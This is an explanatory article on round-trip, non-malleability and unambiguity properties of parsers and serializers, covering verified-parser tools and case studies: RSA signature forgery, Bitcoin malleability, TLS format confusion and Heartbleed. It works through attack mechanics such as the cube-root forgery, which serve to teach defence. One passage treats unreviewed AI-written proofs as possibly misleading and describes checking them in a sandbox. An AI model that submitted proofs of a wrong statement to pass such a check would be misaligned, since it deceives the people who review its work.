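# Round-trip and unambiguity properties as specifications for parsers and serializers

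## What do round-trip and unambiguity properties say?

Programs keep data in numbers, lists and records, while files and networks carry only strings of bytes or characters. A parser turns a string into structured data, and a serializer turns the data back into a string. People who work with text often call the serializer a printer, and some papers on binary data call it an encoder. Parsers are often among the most vulnerable parts of a security application because they read input that an attacker may have written, according to *EverParse* (Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2019), which describes a tool of the same name that generates parsers with proofs about them.

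Most of what makes a parser correct depends on the format it reads, but a few requirements take the same form for every format: parsing should undo serializing, serializing should undo parsing, no string should have two meanings and, where the application needs it, no message should have two encodings. Programmers call the first two "round-trip properties".

### A format for whole numbers

A *message* is any piece of data that a program might store or send, and V is the set of all messages of one kind. A *format* is a relation that determines, for each string b and message m, whether b encodes m. A *format description*, such as a grammar or a schema, defines that relation in a formal language. A *parser* is a function p that takes a string and returns either a message in V or an error, written ⊥. A *serializer* is a function s that takes a message in V and returns a string.

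One format for non-negative integers writes each number in base 128, lowest digit first, with one byte per digit. Each digit fits in seven bits, and the byte's eighth bit is 1 if another byte follows and 0 if not. The number 1 becomes the single byte 01 (bytes here and below are in hexadecimal). The number 300 is 44 + 2 · 128, so it becomes AC 02.

These rules allow unnecessary zero digits at the end. The string 81 00 consists of the digit 1 with its continuation bit set, then the digit 0, so it also encodes 1 + 0 · 128 = 1, as does 81 80 00. WebAssembly, a binary code format that web browsers run, uses the same integer code, and its specification lists 03 and 83 00 as two well-formed encodings of the number 3. It limits only the total length, to two bytes for an 8-bit number.

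Here are a serializer and a parser for the format:

- s(n) is the single byte n if n is below 128. Otherwise it is the byte 128 + (n mod 128), followed by s(⌊n/128⌋).
- p returns b on a single byte b below 128. On a byte b of 128 or more followed by a remainder r, it returns (b − 128) + 128 · p(r), provided p succeeds on r. On every other string it returns ⊥.

### The two identities

The *parse-after-serialize identity* holds when p(s(m)) = m for every message m. The *serialize-after-parse identity* holds when s(m) = b whenever p succeeds on a string b and returns a message m.

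The integer code satisfies the parse-after-serialize identity. For n below 128, the parser reads the byte n and returns n. For larger n, it reads the low digit first and returns (n mod 128) + 128 · p(s(⌊n/128⌋)). If the identity holds for the smaller number ⌊n/128⌋, this equals (n mod 128) + 128 · ⌊n/128⌋, which is n. By induction, the identity holds for all numbers.

The serialize-after-parse identity fails because the parser returns 1 on 81 00, but the serializer turns 1 into 01. The message is only the number 1 and doesn't record how the sender encoded it, so the serializer cannot restore the longer encoding.

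Programmers sometimes choose this combination on purpose. In vu128, a library for a related variable-length integer code, the encoding functions never produce over-long strings, but the decoding functions accept them. Its developers wanted programs to be able to reserve buffer space before they know the number that will go there. Applications that need each number to have a single encoding have to check for over-long strings themselves.

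The identity holds if the parser follows one extra rule. Let p′ behave like p, except that it rejects every string of two or more bytes that ends in 00. If p′ succeeds on a single byte, s writes that byte again. If p′ succeeds on a longer string, the last digit is not zero, so the number is at least 128. The serializer then writes the same first byte and continues with the quotient, which the rest of the string encodes under the same rule. The extra rule defines a new format that is *canonical*, meaning that it allows exactly one encoding of each message.

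Neither identity implies the other. Suppose a parser q accepts only single bytes below 128. Whenever q succeeds, s returns the original byte, so the serialize-after-parse identity holds. But q(s(300)) = ⊥, so the parse-after-serialize identity fails.

### Five properties from EverParse

Ramananandro and colleagues broke the round trip into smaller properties, some of which concern the parser alone. In their notation, p⁻¹(V) is the set of strings the parser accepts, and s(V) is the set of strings the serializer can produce. The last two columns apply each property to the parsers p and p′ from the integer example.

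| Property | Formula | In words | p (accepts 81 00) | p′ (rejects 81 00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with respect to s | p(s(m)) = m for all m in V | the parser returns every message that s has serialized | yes | yes |
| Exact, with respect to s | p⁻¹(V) = s(V) | the parser accepts the strings that s can produce and no others | no | yes |
| Non-malleable | if p(x) = p(y), then x = y or p(x) = ⊥ | the parser accepts at most one string for each message | no | yes |
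| Complete | the successful results of p make up all of V | the parser accepts at least one string for each message | yes | yes |
| Secure | non-malleable and complete | the parser accepts exactly one string for each message | no | yes |

"Correct" here means only that parsing a serialized value returns the original value. "Exact" is weaker than it sounds, because it compares two sets of strings and ignores what the strings mean. If p′ were changed to read 01 as 2 and 02 as 1, it would still be exact with respect to s.

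A parser is correct and exact if and only if it satisfies both identities. Suppose a parser p is correct and exact, and p(b) = m. By exactness, b = s(m′) for some m′. By correctness, p(b) = m′, so m′ = m and s(m) = b, which is the serialize-after-parse identity. Conversely, the serialize-after-parse identity implies that every accepted string is in s(V), and the parse-after-serialize identity implies that the parser accepts every string in s(V).

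"Secure" is also a technical term. It reflects the EverParse group's concern with programs that sign or hash messages, where attackers have exploited malleable parsers to forge signatures. It does not refer to memory errors, which the group treats separately under the name "safe".

### What follows from what

A few lines of reasoning connect these properties, and they use nothing about any particular format.

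The parse-after-serialize identity makes the serializer injective, meaning that different messages get different strings. If s(m₁) = s(m₂), then applying p to both sides gives m₁ = m₂. The identity also makes the parser complete, since parsing s(m) returns m for every message m.

*The serialize-after-parse identity makes the parser non-malleable.* Suppose p(x) and p(y) are the same message m. Then x = s(m) and y = s(m), so x = y.

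A non-malleable and complete parser p has exactly one correct serializer. For each message m, completeness gives at least one string b with p(b) = m, and non-malleability gives at most one. Let s(m) be that string. Then p(s(m)) = m, which is the parse-after-serialize identity, and any serializer that satisfies this identity must return the same string. The serialize-after-parse identity also holds, because if p(b) = m, then b is the only string that parses to m, so s(p(b)) = b. Ramananandro and colleagues write this serializer as p⁻¹.

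Without non-malleability, a parser can have more than one correct serializer. Let s₂ behave like s except that it writes the number 1 as 81 00. The lenient parser p reads 81 00 as 1, so s and s₂ are both correct serializers for p. A secure parser determines its serializer, so a specification can omit the serializer.

### Strings with two meanings

A format is *unambiguous* when no string encodes two different messages. *SpecMon* (2024), a paper on monitoring security protocols while they run, uses an equivalent definition from earlier work by Mödersheim and Katsoris, under which each string can be parsed in at most one way.

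Ambiguity is a property of a format, not of a parser. A parser is a function, so it returns one answer for each string even if the format is ambiguous. Suppose a format encodes a pair of words by writing one directly after the other. The string "notable" then encodes both (not, able) and (no, table). One parser might prefer the longer first word and always return (not, able), while another might prefer the shorter and always return (no, table). Running either parser repeatedly will never reveal that the sender might have meant the other pair.

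Neither pair has any other encoding, so every serializer that follows the format must write "notable" for both. Such a serializer is not injective, so by the derivation above no parser satisfies the parse-after-serialize identity with it. Binary protocols commonly avoid this problem by stating the length of the first word before the word. The small format language that *SpecMon* adopts requires such a length for every variable-length field except the last, and Mödersheim and Katsoris proved that all formats built this way are unambiguous.

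A serializer can also satisfy the parse-after-serialize identity when the format is ambiguous. If two messages share an encoding but each also has one of its own, the serializer can produce only the unshared encodings. Another program that follows the format may still write the shared string, which does not identify a single message. A proof about one parser and one serializer therefore does not always show whether the format is unambiguous.

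The integer code has the opposite fault. Each string has at most one meaning, so the code is unambiguous, but the number 1 has many encodings, so the code is not canonical.

### One statement for many formats

The formulas above don't depend on integers, words or bytes with continuation bits, only on a set of messages, a parser and a serializer. Anyone can fill in those three for a new format and get a precise claim. This makes the properties attractive as specifications, because the hard work of saying what one wants is done only once.

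*Vest* (Cai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a framework that generates verified parsers and serializers in Rust from a format description. Its source code contains the two identities as theorem statements about an unspecified message type, parser and serializer. Every component of the library must supply all three and prove both theorems about them. The consequences derived above then follow automatically, with proofs one or two lines long. For instance, applying the serialize-after-parse theorem once to each of the two strings proves that a parser is non-malleable.

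The statements in Vest differ from the formulas above in one detail. Parsers often read a message from the front of a longer input, so they return both the message and the number n of bytes consumed. The parse-after-serialize identity then requires the parser to consume all of s(m), and the serialize-after-parse identity requires s(m) to equal the first n bytes of the input.

Other groups have written nearly the same specification. In *Verified Secure Zero-Copy Parsers for Authenticated Message Formats*, a slide deck on EverParse, the serializer type takes a parser p as a parameter and contains only functions that p undoes. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) repeats the definition for CBOR, a compact binary data format. *VUPER* (2026), which presents a verified parser for messages described in ASN.1 notation, also formalizes the round-trip properties first, then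 builds a library of small verified parsers and a compiler that assembles them for any ASN.1 definition.

The identities are general because they don't refer to the format, but for the same reason they can establish only that a parser and a serializer agree with each other. Agreement with the format description is a separate property, *conformity*. Checking it requires either the description or a *reference parser*, which is generated or proved from the description and can be compared with other parsers. *VUPER* uses its parser as a trusted oracle for testing other parsers.

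### Checking a proof by machine

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. In Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, a small kernel makes the final check, and Rocq's *Introduction and Contents* explains that this check is separate from the far larger machinery that helps people find proofs. F\*, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and Verus, a verification tool for Rust, work directly on programs and pass many proof steps to an automatic solver.

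An examiner who grades code by such a check writes down the theorem, for example the two identities over a fixed set V. The candidate submits p, s and a proof, and the machine accepts or rejects the proof. An accepted proof covers every message and every string, which testing cannot do when there are infinitely many. Testing can also miss faults systematically. A tester who serializes each number from 0 to a million and parses the result will find no fault in the lenient parser p, because s never produces 81 00. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the property may be false or the candidate may just not have found the proof. A counterexample such as 81 00 shows that the property is false.

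The examiner still has to state the right theorem, because Lean's kernel checks whether a theorem has a valid proof, not what its statement means. For submissions from people one does not trust, Lean's developers recommend writing the statement in a trusted place and running a tool called comparator. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one. The developers put unreviewed proofs from AI systems in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. This procedure would not catch a human error in the trusted statement. For instance, if the examiner let the candidate choose V, an empty V and a parser that rejects everything would satisfy both identities.

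The function in the theorem also differs from the program that runs. In Vest, the identities concern mathematical functions on byte sequences, and a second set of proofs ties the executable Rust code to them. The executable parser must return the same result as the mathematical one, including failures. The executable serializer may fail for lack of buffer space, which the mathematical one never does, but whenever it succeeds it must write the same bytes. EverParse translates its verified code into C, so the C compiler must also be trusted. For the highest assurance, Ramananandro and colleagues suggest CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof of correctness.

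## Why is it not enough that parsing undoes serializing?

The parse-after-serialize identity constrains a parser only on the strings that its serializer writes. The parser may do anything on other strings, and attackers can send those too. Several well-known security failures occurred in software that correctly read every message from honest senders.

### Forging a signature with a cube root

An RSA signature shows that the holder of a private key approved a document. The matching public key consists of a large number N, the modulus, and an exponent e, which is 3 in some older keys. The signer turns the document into a number M below N and uses the private key to compute a signature σ with σᵉ mod N = M. A verifier computes σᵉ mod N and inspects the result. Nobody knows a feasible way to find σ for a given M without the private key.

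The standard PKCS #1 v1.5 lays down how the signer builds M. The signer first hashes the document to a short string h, which takes 20 bytes with the hash function SHA-1. A small ASN.1 structure holds h and an identifier a for the hash function. Padding in front makes the whole string as long as N:

00 01 FF FF … FF 00 ‖ ρ(a, h)

The sign ‖ joins strings, and ρ is the serializer for the ASN.1 structure. The serializer follows DER, a set of encoding rules that should give each value exactly one encoding.

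In August 2006 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher told a conference that some verifiers stripped the padding, parsed the structure and compared h with the document's hash, but never checked whether more bytes followed. Finney (2006), in *Bleichenbacher's RSA signature forgery based on implementation error*, wrote up the attack from his notes. The forger shortens the padding, moves the structure to the left and fills the space behind it with garbage:

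00 01 FF … FF 00 ‖ ρ(a, h) ‖ garbage

With e = 3, the forger needs a σ whose cube modulo N has this form. If σ³ is smaller than N, reducing it modulo N changes nothing, so the forger can take an ordinary cube root. Few numbers are perfect cubes, but because the verifier accepts any garbage, the forger can look for one in a huge range of numbers.

Finney's example uses a 3072-bit modulus and SHA-1. Let D be the number formed by the last 00 of the padding and ρ(a, h), together 288 bits, and let K = 2²⁸⁸ − D. If 2072 bits of garbage follow the hash, the verifier accepts every number of the form 2³⁰⁵⁷ − K·2²⁰⁷² + garbage. The forger makes small changes to the document until K is a multiple of 3 and then sets

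σ = 2¹⁰¹⁹ − K·2³⁴/3.

Cubing gives

σ³ = 2³⁰⁵⁷ − K·2²⁰⁷² + K²·2¹⁰⁸⁷/3 − K³·2¹⁰²/27.

The first two terms are the ones the verifier checks for, and the forger produced them without using the private key. Since K is below 2²⁸⁸, the last two add up to a positive number below 2¹⁶⁶², which fits in the 2072 bits of garbage.

Let π be the ASN.1 parser in such a verifier. The parse-after-serialize identity holds, because π(ρ(a, h)) = (a, h) for every pair. But π also returns (a, h) on ρ(a, h) ‖ z for every string z. The serialize-after-parse identity excludes this behaviour, because it would require ρ(a, h) to equal ρ(a, h) ‖ z, which is false for any nonempty z.

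Even that identity helps only if it covers the whole string. *PKCS#1 signature validation* (2014), a blog post on ImperialViolet by a developer of the cryptographic library BoringSSL, calls it reasonable for a general-purpose ASN.1 parser to ignore trailing data. Such a parser may report that it consumed n bytes, and the identity in Vest's form then covers only those n bytes. A verifier with a fully proved parser could still be vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack if its own code never compared n with the length of the input.

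### The same forgery through other gaps

Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' keys, rarely used 3072-bit keys, so Kühn, Pyshkin and colleagues adapted the forgery to 1024 bits in *Variants of Bleichenbacher's Low-Exponent Attack on PKCS#1 RSA Signatures*. At that size, the padding, structure and hash take up at least 46 of the 128 bytes, and the remaining 82 are too few to reach a perfect cube every time. About one attempt in 2¹⁷ succeeds, so the forger keeps changing the expiry time of a false certificate by one second until one works. This search took two to three minutes on a laptop of the time. Browsers such as Firefox, Opera and Konqueror trusted authorities whose keys had exponent 3, so a forger could issue certificates in those authorities' names and read encrypted traffic.

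Checking for trailing bytes was not enough to prevent forgery. The ASN.1 structure has an optional field for parameters of the hash function, which the usual hash functions don't need, and some verifiers skipped it without checking its contents. A forger can hide the garbage there. This is harder because the hash is now at the end of the number, so the forger must control both ends of the cube. Kühn and colleagues set the low end by solving x³ ≡ w modulo a power of two, which is always possible for odd w, and the high end by approximating a cube root. A vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, accepted the forged signature.

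A third cause came to light in 2014 in NSS, the library that Firefox and Chrome then used. ASN.1 can spread a length over many bytes, and NSS shifted those bytes into an integer without checking for overflow. It kept only the last four or eight bytes, depending on the machine, so an attacker could put anything in the earlier ones. Antoine Delignat-Lavaud, later one of EverParse's developers, had pointed out a loose check on the parameter field, and Brian Smith found the overflow while examining the same code. Debian's *CVE-2014-1568* lists the flaw under "signature malleability".

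Five years later, in *Analyzing Semantic Correctness with Symbolic Execution*, Chau, Yahyazadeh and colleagues examined 15 open-source verifiers by running them on unknown inputs and collecting the conditions under which they accept. They found faults in six, and four of those allowed new variants of the forgery. In some cases a larger modulus made the attack easier.

The fault was still turning up in July 2026, when the CERT Coordination Center's *node-forge Signature Forgery Vulnerabilities in RSA-PKCS and ED25519 Implementations* (2026) reported it in a popular JavaScript library, which accepted extra fields in the ASN.1 structure and padding that was too short. According to *CVE-2026-33894* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a flaw from 2022 had allowed garbage outside the structure, and the new one allowed it inside. The CERT Coordination Center considered the problem fully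 fixed in version 1.4.0. But *CVE-2026-85393*, in the security company Rapid7's database, describes the fix as incomplete, because that version still lets a forger put garbage into a smaller sequence nested inside the structure.

All of these parsers satisfied the parse-after-serialize identity on ordinary signatures but accepted many encodings of the same message. Programmers fixed these gaps one at a time, though a proof of the serialize-after-parse identity for the whole structure would have ruled them all out.

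A verifier can also do without a parser. It has the document, so it can compute h, serialize the one string that a correct signature must produce, and compare all the bytes. ImperialViolet recommends this method and notes that Go's library has always used it. Finney's *Why the exponent 3 error happened* gives a similar explanation for why the encryption programs PGP and GnuPG escaped the 2006 attack. OpenPGP sends the choice of hash function outside the signed data, so a program can treat the ASN.1 part as a fixed string of bytes and compare it together with the hash.

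### Bitcoin transactions with two identifiers

Malleability can cause damage without any forgery. The node-forge library also accepted altered Ed25519 signatures. An Ed25519 signature contains a number S, and the check depends only on the remainder when S is divided by a constant L. The standard requires S to be below L, but node-forge accepted S + L too. Anyone could therefore turn a valid signature into a second valid one, which causes trouble for a program that treats the signature's bytes as unique.

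Bitcoin had the same kind of problem on a larger scale. A Bitcoin transaction transfers money from earlier transactions to new owners, and the network identifies it by a hash of its serialized bytes. A signature cannot cover itself, so the sender signs a version of the transaction with a placeholder where the signature will go. But the hash covers the finished transaction, including the signature and its encoding.

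That encoding allowed the same transaction to be written in more than one way. A short script in the transaction places the signature and the public key on a stack. It usually gives the length of each item in one byte, such as hexadecimal 48 for a signature of 72 bytes. The script language also allows 4D 48 00, where 4D means that a two-byte length follows. Rewriting both lengths this way adds four bytes and changes the transaction's identifier, but the signature stays valid. OpenSSL, which checked the signatures, also accepted several encodings besides DER. Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues (2013), in *How to deal with malleability of BitCoin transactions*, warned about contracts that rely on a "refund" transaction to recover a deposit. Transactions refer to earlier ones by hash, so a refund prepared in advance can become useless if someone changes the deposit's identifier.

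A thief can exploit the weakness by asking an exchange to pay out his bitcoins, catching the transaction on the network, re-encoding it and broadcasting the copy. Only one version can take effect. If the copy does, he has his money, but an exchange that looks only for the original identifier will conclude that the payment failed and may credit him again. Bitcoin Core, the standard client, isn't vulnerable to this because it tracks unspent money.

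Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, blamed such attacks when it collapsed in February 2014 with a reported loss of 850,000 bitcoins. Decker and Wattenhofer (2014) tested this claim in *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox*, using network traffic they had recorded since January 2013 from about a fifth of the reachable computers. They stripped the signature scripts from all transactions and grouped those whose signed parts were identical.

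| Period | Groups of conflicting transactions | Bitcoins involved |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to 7 February 2014, when Mt. Gox stopped withdrawals | 421 | 1,811.58 |
| 8 and 9 February | 1,062 | 5,470 |
| 10 and 11 February, after Mt. Gox publicly blamed malleability | 25,752 | 286,076 |

Over the whole recording, attempts involved 302,700 bitcoins, but the network confirmed the altered copy in only 5,670 cases, worth 64,564 bitcoins. Ramananandro and colleagues cite the study for about 300,000 bitcoins confirmed under a changed identifier, but that figure includes failed attempts. Decker and Wattenhofer applied the success rate to the first period and concluded that thieves could have taken only 386 bitcoins, from Mt. Gox and everyone else combined, before withdrawals stopped. Their data do not cover the years before 2013 and cannot show whether a victim paid twice. The large wave of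 attacks came after the exchange's announcement and was probably the work of imitators.

The repair took several attempts. The developer Pieter Wuille proposed a set of rules in 2014. *Dealing with malleability*, on bips.dev, lists nine sources of the problem and states that new rules could remove only the first six and part of the seventh. A canonical format would not remove the ninth, because a sender with the private key can always sign again, and the new valid signature is a different message, not another encoding of the same one. Wuille, writing as sipa (2015), withdrew the proposal in *Mark BIP62 as withdrawn*, partly because every new type of complex transaction might need new rules.

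The network did adopt a narrower rule from *Strict DER signatures* (Wuille, 2015), which restricted signatures to strict DER. Quaxio's *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability in 2018* calls a later change, Segregated Witness, the cleaner solution. This change removes the signature from the data that determines the transaction identifier, so re-encoding a signature no longer changes the identifier.

### A TLS message without a type

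The next failure came from an ambiguity in the format itself, so no strict parser could have fixed it. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, starts with a negotiation in which client and server choose a method for agreeing on a key. The server then sends a message named ServerKeyExchange containing the numbers that method needs. Two of the methods, ordinary Diffie–Hellman and its elliptic-curve version, use different kinds of numbers, and the server signs them.

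The message contains no field that identifies the method. Programmers call this an *untagged union*, meaning that a string may belong to any of several formats and contains nothing to show which. The receiver is supposed to know the method from the negotiation. But TLS relies on ServerKeyExchange to secure the negotiation, so the receiver interprets the message using information that an attacker may have altered. Ramananandro and colleagues describe a practical attack, reported by Mavrogiannopoulos and colleagues, in which the receiver takes numbers signed for one method as numbers for the other, and the signature still verifies because the signed bytes are unchanged.

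The attack would still work even if a developer proved both round-trip identities for each method separately, because the combined format is ambiguous in the same way as the pairs of words that both became "notable". Ramananandro and colleagues point out two more untagged unions in TLS, one of them in version 1.3.

The same confusion can arise between messages from different parts of a protocol. Suppose a server signs 16-byte login challenges from its clients, and uses the same key to sign payment orders made of an 8-byte account number and an 8-byte amount. Both formats are canonical, but an attacker who sends the bytes of a payment order as a login challenge receives a valid signature on the order. Proofs about the individual parsers cannot rule this out, because it depends on whether formats that share a key can produce the same bytes. They cannot if each kind of message starts with its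 own tag.

Cai and colleagues list such "format confusion attacks" separately from parser malleability and credit them to Wallez's 2023 work on Comparse, a framework for proving that protocol formats are secure. Two verification projects from 2025, the protocol compiler OwlC and the certificate validator Verdict, build on Vest's parsers.

Proofs about whole protocols often represent messages more abstractly than as bytes. *LeanDY* (Jeanteur, Solitro and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean library for such proofs and uses it to model Bitcoin-like transactions with separate signatures. In its introductory example, messages are symbolic terms such as "hash of M" or "signature on M", and terms of different shapes are different by definition. In a running program, two different messages could be serialized to the same bytes, so a proof over terms applies only if the program's formats distinguish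 every pair of messages that the terms distinguish.

### What Heartbleed had to do with it

Heartbleed, perhaps the best-known parser bug, was of a different kind. One side of a TLS connection sends a payload in a heartbeat message, and the other returns it to show that the connection is alive. A two-byte field in the message gives the payload's length. OpenSSL did not check this length against the amount of data received, so an attacker could claim a long payload, send a short one and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory. Ramananandro and colleagues cite an estimate that the flaw affected up to 55% of the top websites.

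The two identities describe mathematical functions, which don't access memory. A C program can return the right result for every string and still read past the end of its input. Heartbleed's output was visibly wrong, because the returned payload was longer than the string that contained it, but a program that read too far and then discarded the extra bytes would violate neither identity. Ruling out such reads requires a separate proof of memory safety, which EverParse and Vest also provide.

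The format made the mistake easier. TLS normally puts a length before every variable-length field, but the heartbeat's padding has none, so the receiver has to calculate the padding's length from the size of the enclosing record. EverParse's input language cannot express that rule. Ramananandro and colleagues believe that the usual length prefix would probably have prevented the disaster.

### Should a receiver be tolerant?

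The robustness principle, an old maxim of internet engineering, is that programs should be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. The argument for it is that standards leave gaps, programmers fill them in different ways, and a receiver that rejects every deviation cuts off people whose software otherwise works.

For a long time, for example, PKCS #1 did not clearly specify whether a hash function without parameters gets an empty two-byte parameter field or no field at all. The empty field is now the official form, but NSS kept accepting both forms after its repair. BoringSSL accepts only the official form, and its developer wrote in 2014 that it remained to be seen whether this would last.

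Finney ended his account of the forgery by warning that signature verification is "no place for laxity or permissiveness". ImperialViolet objected to several loose encodings that OpenSSL still accepted, although nobody knew of an attack that exploited them.

Advocates of strict and tolerant parsing often have different uses of the data in mind. If nobody signs, hashes or compares the bytes, a second encoding of a number does little harm, and vu128's tolerance for over-long integers is a sensible convenience. Once a signature or an identifier depends on the bytes, an attacker can choose among the tolerated variations. Tolerance can also be limited to specific variations. After its repair, NSS serialized both accepted forms of the expected structure and compared the signature's content with each, which leaves no room for garbage bytes. Other formats that must allow several encodings need more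 general remedies. How often strict parsing rejects real messages, for instance in 5G traffic, has to be measured.

Bitcoin's experience also weakens the claim that tolerance helps systems work together. Its main client used OpenSSL to check signatures, so the encodings that OpenSSL tolerated became unwritten rules of Bitcoin. Wuille's mailing-list proposal *Strict DER signatures* (2015) cited a new OpenSSL release whose incompatible behaviour had caused nodes to reject the blockchain, and proposed stating exactly which encodings are valid.

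## How does a whole format inherit the properties from its parts?

The node-forge and NSS forgeries hid bytes at different depths of one structure, so a proof that rules them out has to cover every level. A large protocol has hundreds of structures, and proving the identities from scratch for each would take far too long. EverParse builds parsers with *combinators*, functions that take parsers for the parts of a format and return a parser for the whole. Its library, LowParse, contains a modest number of combinators, and the developers had to write the proofs for each only once. When someone assembles a new format, F\* only has to check that the parts fit together.

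Two parsers can each satisfy both round-trip identities while their combination violates one of them. LowParse places conditions on combining parsers to prevent this.

### Parsers that stop early

A parser for one part of a message cannot consume the whole input, because other parts follow, so non-malleability is defined only on the bytes it consumes. Ramananandro and colleagues call such a parser non-malleable if, whenever it returns the same message for two inputs, it consumes the same number of bytes from both and those bytes are identical, even if the remaining bytes differ.

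They also define the *strong prefix property*. A parser has it if, whenever it succeeds after consuming n bytes, it gives the same result on every input with the same first n bytes. Such a parser never looks ahead. A parser that reads one byte has the property, but one that reads items until the input runs out does not, because one more byte at the end changes its result.

### Two lists in a row

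LowParse's plist combinator turns a parser for one item into a parser for a list by applying the item parser repeatedly until the input is used up. With one-byte numbers as items, the list [1, 2] becomes 01 02, and both identities hold.

If a format puts two such lists one after the other, the pairs ([1], [2]) and ([1, 2], []) both serialize to 01 02. The parser for the first list takes both bytes, so the combined parser returns ([1, 2], []), and the parse-after-serialize identity fails for ([1], [2]).

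If two formats satisfy the serialize-after-parse identity, so does their pair, with no further condition. Suppose p₁ consumes n₁ bytes and returns x₁, and p₂ consumes the next n₂ bytes and returns x₂. Then s₁(x₁) is the first n₁ bytes and s₂(x₂) is the next n₂, so their concatenation is exactly what the pair parser consumed.

The parse-after-serialize identity needs an extra condition to carry over to a pair. For p₁ alone, it specifies only what p₁ does on s₁(x₁), but in a pair p₁ receives s₁(x₁) followed by s₂(x₂). If p₁ has the strong prefix property, it still returns x₁ after consuming exactly the bytes of s₁(x₁), and p₂ receives s₂(x₂).

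Putting a length in front of the first list repairs the format. With one byte for the length, ([1], [2]) becomes 01 01 02 and ([1, 2], []) becomes 02 01 02. The second list needs no length if nothing follows it. The repair uses a combinator called trunc, which runs a parser on only the first n bytes and succeeds only if the parser consumes all of them. Later bytes never reach the inner parser, so the result has the strong prefix property even if the inner parser lacks it. Requiring the inner parser to consume all n bytes also prevents garbage between the end of a message and its declared end.

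### When the second part depends on the first

To use a length it has read, a parser must choose its second step based on the result of its first. LowParse's combinator and_then does this. It takes a parser p and a parser q[x] for each possible result x of p. The combined parser runs p, then runs q[x] on the remaining input and returns only the result of q[x].

Let p read one byte, and let every q[x] consume nothing and return 0. Each of these parsers is non-malleable on its own, but the combination returns 0 on all 256 bytes. A serializer that writes 00 for the message 0 satisfies the parse-after-serialize identity but fails the serialize-after-parse identity on 01. This is the reverse of what happened to the lists.

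The problem is that the combined parser discards x. LowParse therefore requires that if q[x₁] and q[x₂] can return the same value, then x₁ = x₂. Under this condition, if the combination returns the same value on two inputs, p must have returned the same x on both. Since p and q[x] are both non-malleable, each consumed the same bytes on both inputs. Ramananandro and colleagues mention the condition in a sentence about the strong prefix property, but the byte-then-zero parser has that property and lacks non-malleability.

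A *tagged union* begins with a tag that determines the format of the rest. For tagged unions, LowParse requires a function f that computes the tag from the message, and each parser q[x] may return only messages whose tag is x. If q[x₁] and q[x₂] return the same message m, then x₁ = f(m) = x₂, so the side condition holds automatically. The function f also makes it possible to write a serializer, which outputs f(m) and then the rest of m. LowParse offers no serializer for and_then in general.

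Length-prefixed data is a special case in which a message's tag is the length of its serialized form. The parser reads the length, checks that it is in the permitted range, and applies trunc. The message type has no field for the length, so a program cannot supply a wrong one.

An enumeration assigns numbers to names. LowParse accepts a table of names and numbers only if each name and each number occurs once. A shared number would give one string two meanings, and a name with two numbers would give one message two encodings. TLS also needs enumerations that allow for future additions, because a server should treat an encryption method it doesn't know as unknown but valid. LowParse therefore offers open enumerations, which keep unrecognized numbers unchanged. Many TLS programs wrongly reject unknown values, so Chrome sends undefined ones at random to make connections to those programs fail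 and get the bug noticed.

Untagged unions, such as the ServerKeyExchange message, have no tag to compute, so EverParse lets the application pass one to the parser as an extra argument. The guarantee then holds only if the application passes the right tag, an assumption that the attack on TLS exploited.

### One TLS message from description to C

EverParse's users don't normally write combinators. They write a description in the notation that internet standards use for TLS, and a compiler named QuackyDucky translates it. The message that opens a TLS connection, ClientHello, has six fields:

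| Field | Contents | Fewest bytes | Most bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 bytes | 2 | 2 |
| Random | 32 bytes | 32 | 32 |
| Session identifier | 1-byte length, then 0 to 32 bytes | 1 | 33 |
| Cipher suites | 2-byte length, then 2 to 65,534 bytes | 4 | 65,536 |
| Compression methods | 1-byte length, then 1 to 255 bytes | 2 | 256 |
| Extensions | 2-byte length, then 0 to 65,535 bytes | 2 | 65,537 |
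| Whole message | | 43 | 131,396 |

QuackyDucky first generates an F\* type for the messages. The type includes the format's limits, so the list of cipher suites must have between 1 and 32,767 two-byte entries. These limits ensure that the serializer has a valid encoding for every message of the type.

QuackyDucky next generates a parser and a serializer as mathematical functions, built from LowParse's combinators. F\* accepts the parser only if it is non-malleable and QuackyDucky's bounds of 43 and 131,396 bytes are correct for it. F\* accepts the serializer only if it satisfies the parse-after-serialize identity. The serialize-after-parse identity then follows from non-malleability.

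QuackyDucky then generates executable code in a subset of F\* that resembles C. This code includes a *validator*, which checks a message in place in memory, and *accessors*, which compute where a field begins. F\* proves that the validator succeeds exactly when the mathematical parser does, and that both return the same end position. C has no convenient way to pass functions around as combinators do, so F\* first specializes the combinators to the particular format. KaRaMeL (formerly KReMLin) then translates the result into ordinary C functions.

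Suppose a server needs to count the cipher suites a client offered. It runs the validator, then locates the field and computes the count. After compilation, that second step adds 34 to skip the version and the random bytes, reads the session identifier's length to skip it, then reads the two-byte length of the cipher suites and halves it. Programmers call such code *zero-copy* because it never builds a list in memory.

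### Trusted and checked parts

A user of EverParse has to trust F\*, the automatic theorem prover Z3 that it calls, KaRaMeL and the C compiler. The user doesn't have to trust LowParse or QuackyDucky, because F\* checks LowParse's proofs and every line that QuackyDucky generates.

Ramananandro and colleagues write that the format description must be trusted for "liveness, but not for security", meaning that a mistake in it can produce messages that other programs reject but cannot produce a malleable parser. They rely on testing against other programs to find such mistakes. The same reasoning applies to QuackyDucky, because nobody has formalized what its input language means, and F\* compares the generated code with a specification that QuackyDucky also generated. If QuackyDucky swapped two fields of the same type in both the code and the specification, F\* would accept the result, and the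 proofs would hold for a slightly different format from the one described.

The team extracted the TLS definitions from the standards automatically, then merged and corrected them by hand. TLS 1.2 and 1.3 use the same tag for two incompatible certificate messages, so the team gave each version its own message type. The standard is unclear about which enumerations are open, so the team had to mark them. They also found that the standard for one extension had dropped a length field as redundant, although without it a receiver cannot distinguish an empty ticket from no ticket.

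### Size and speed of the generated code

The team described all 293 data types of TLS 1.0 to 1.3, along with two smaller formats.

| Format | Lines of description | Lines of generated F\* | Time to verify | Lines of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
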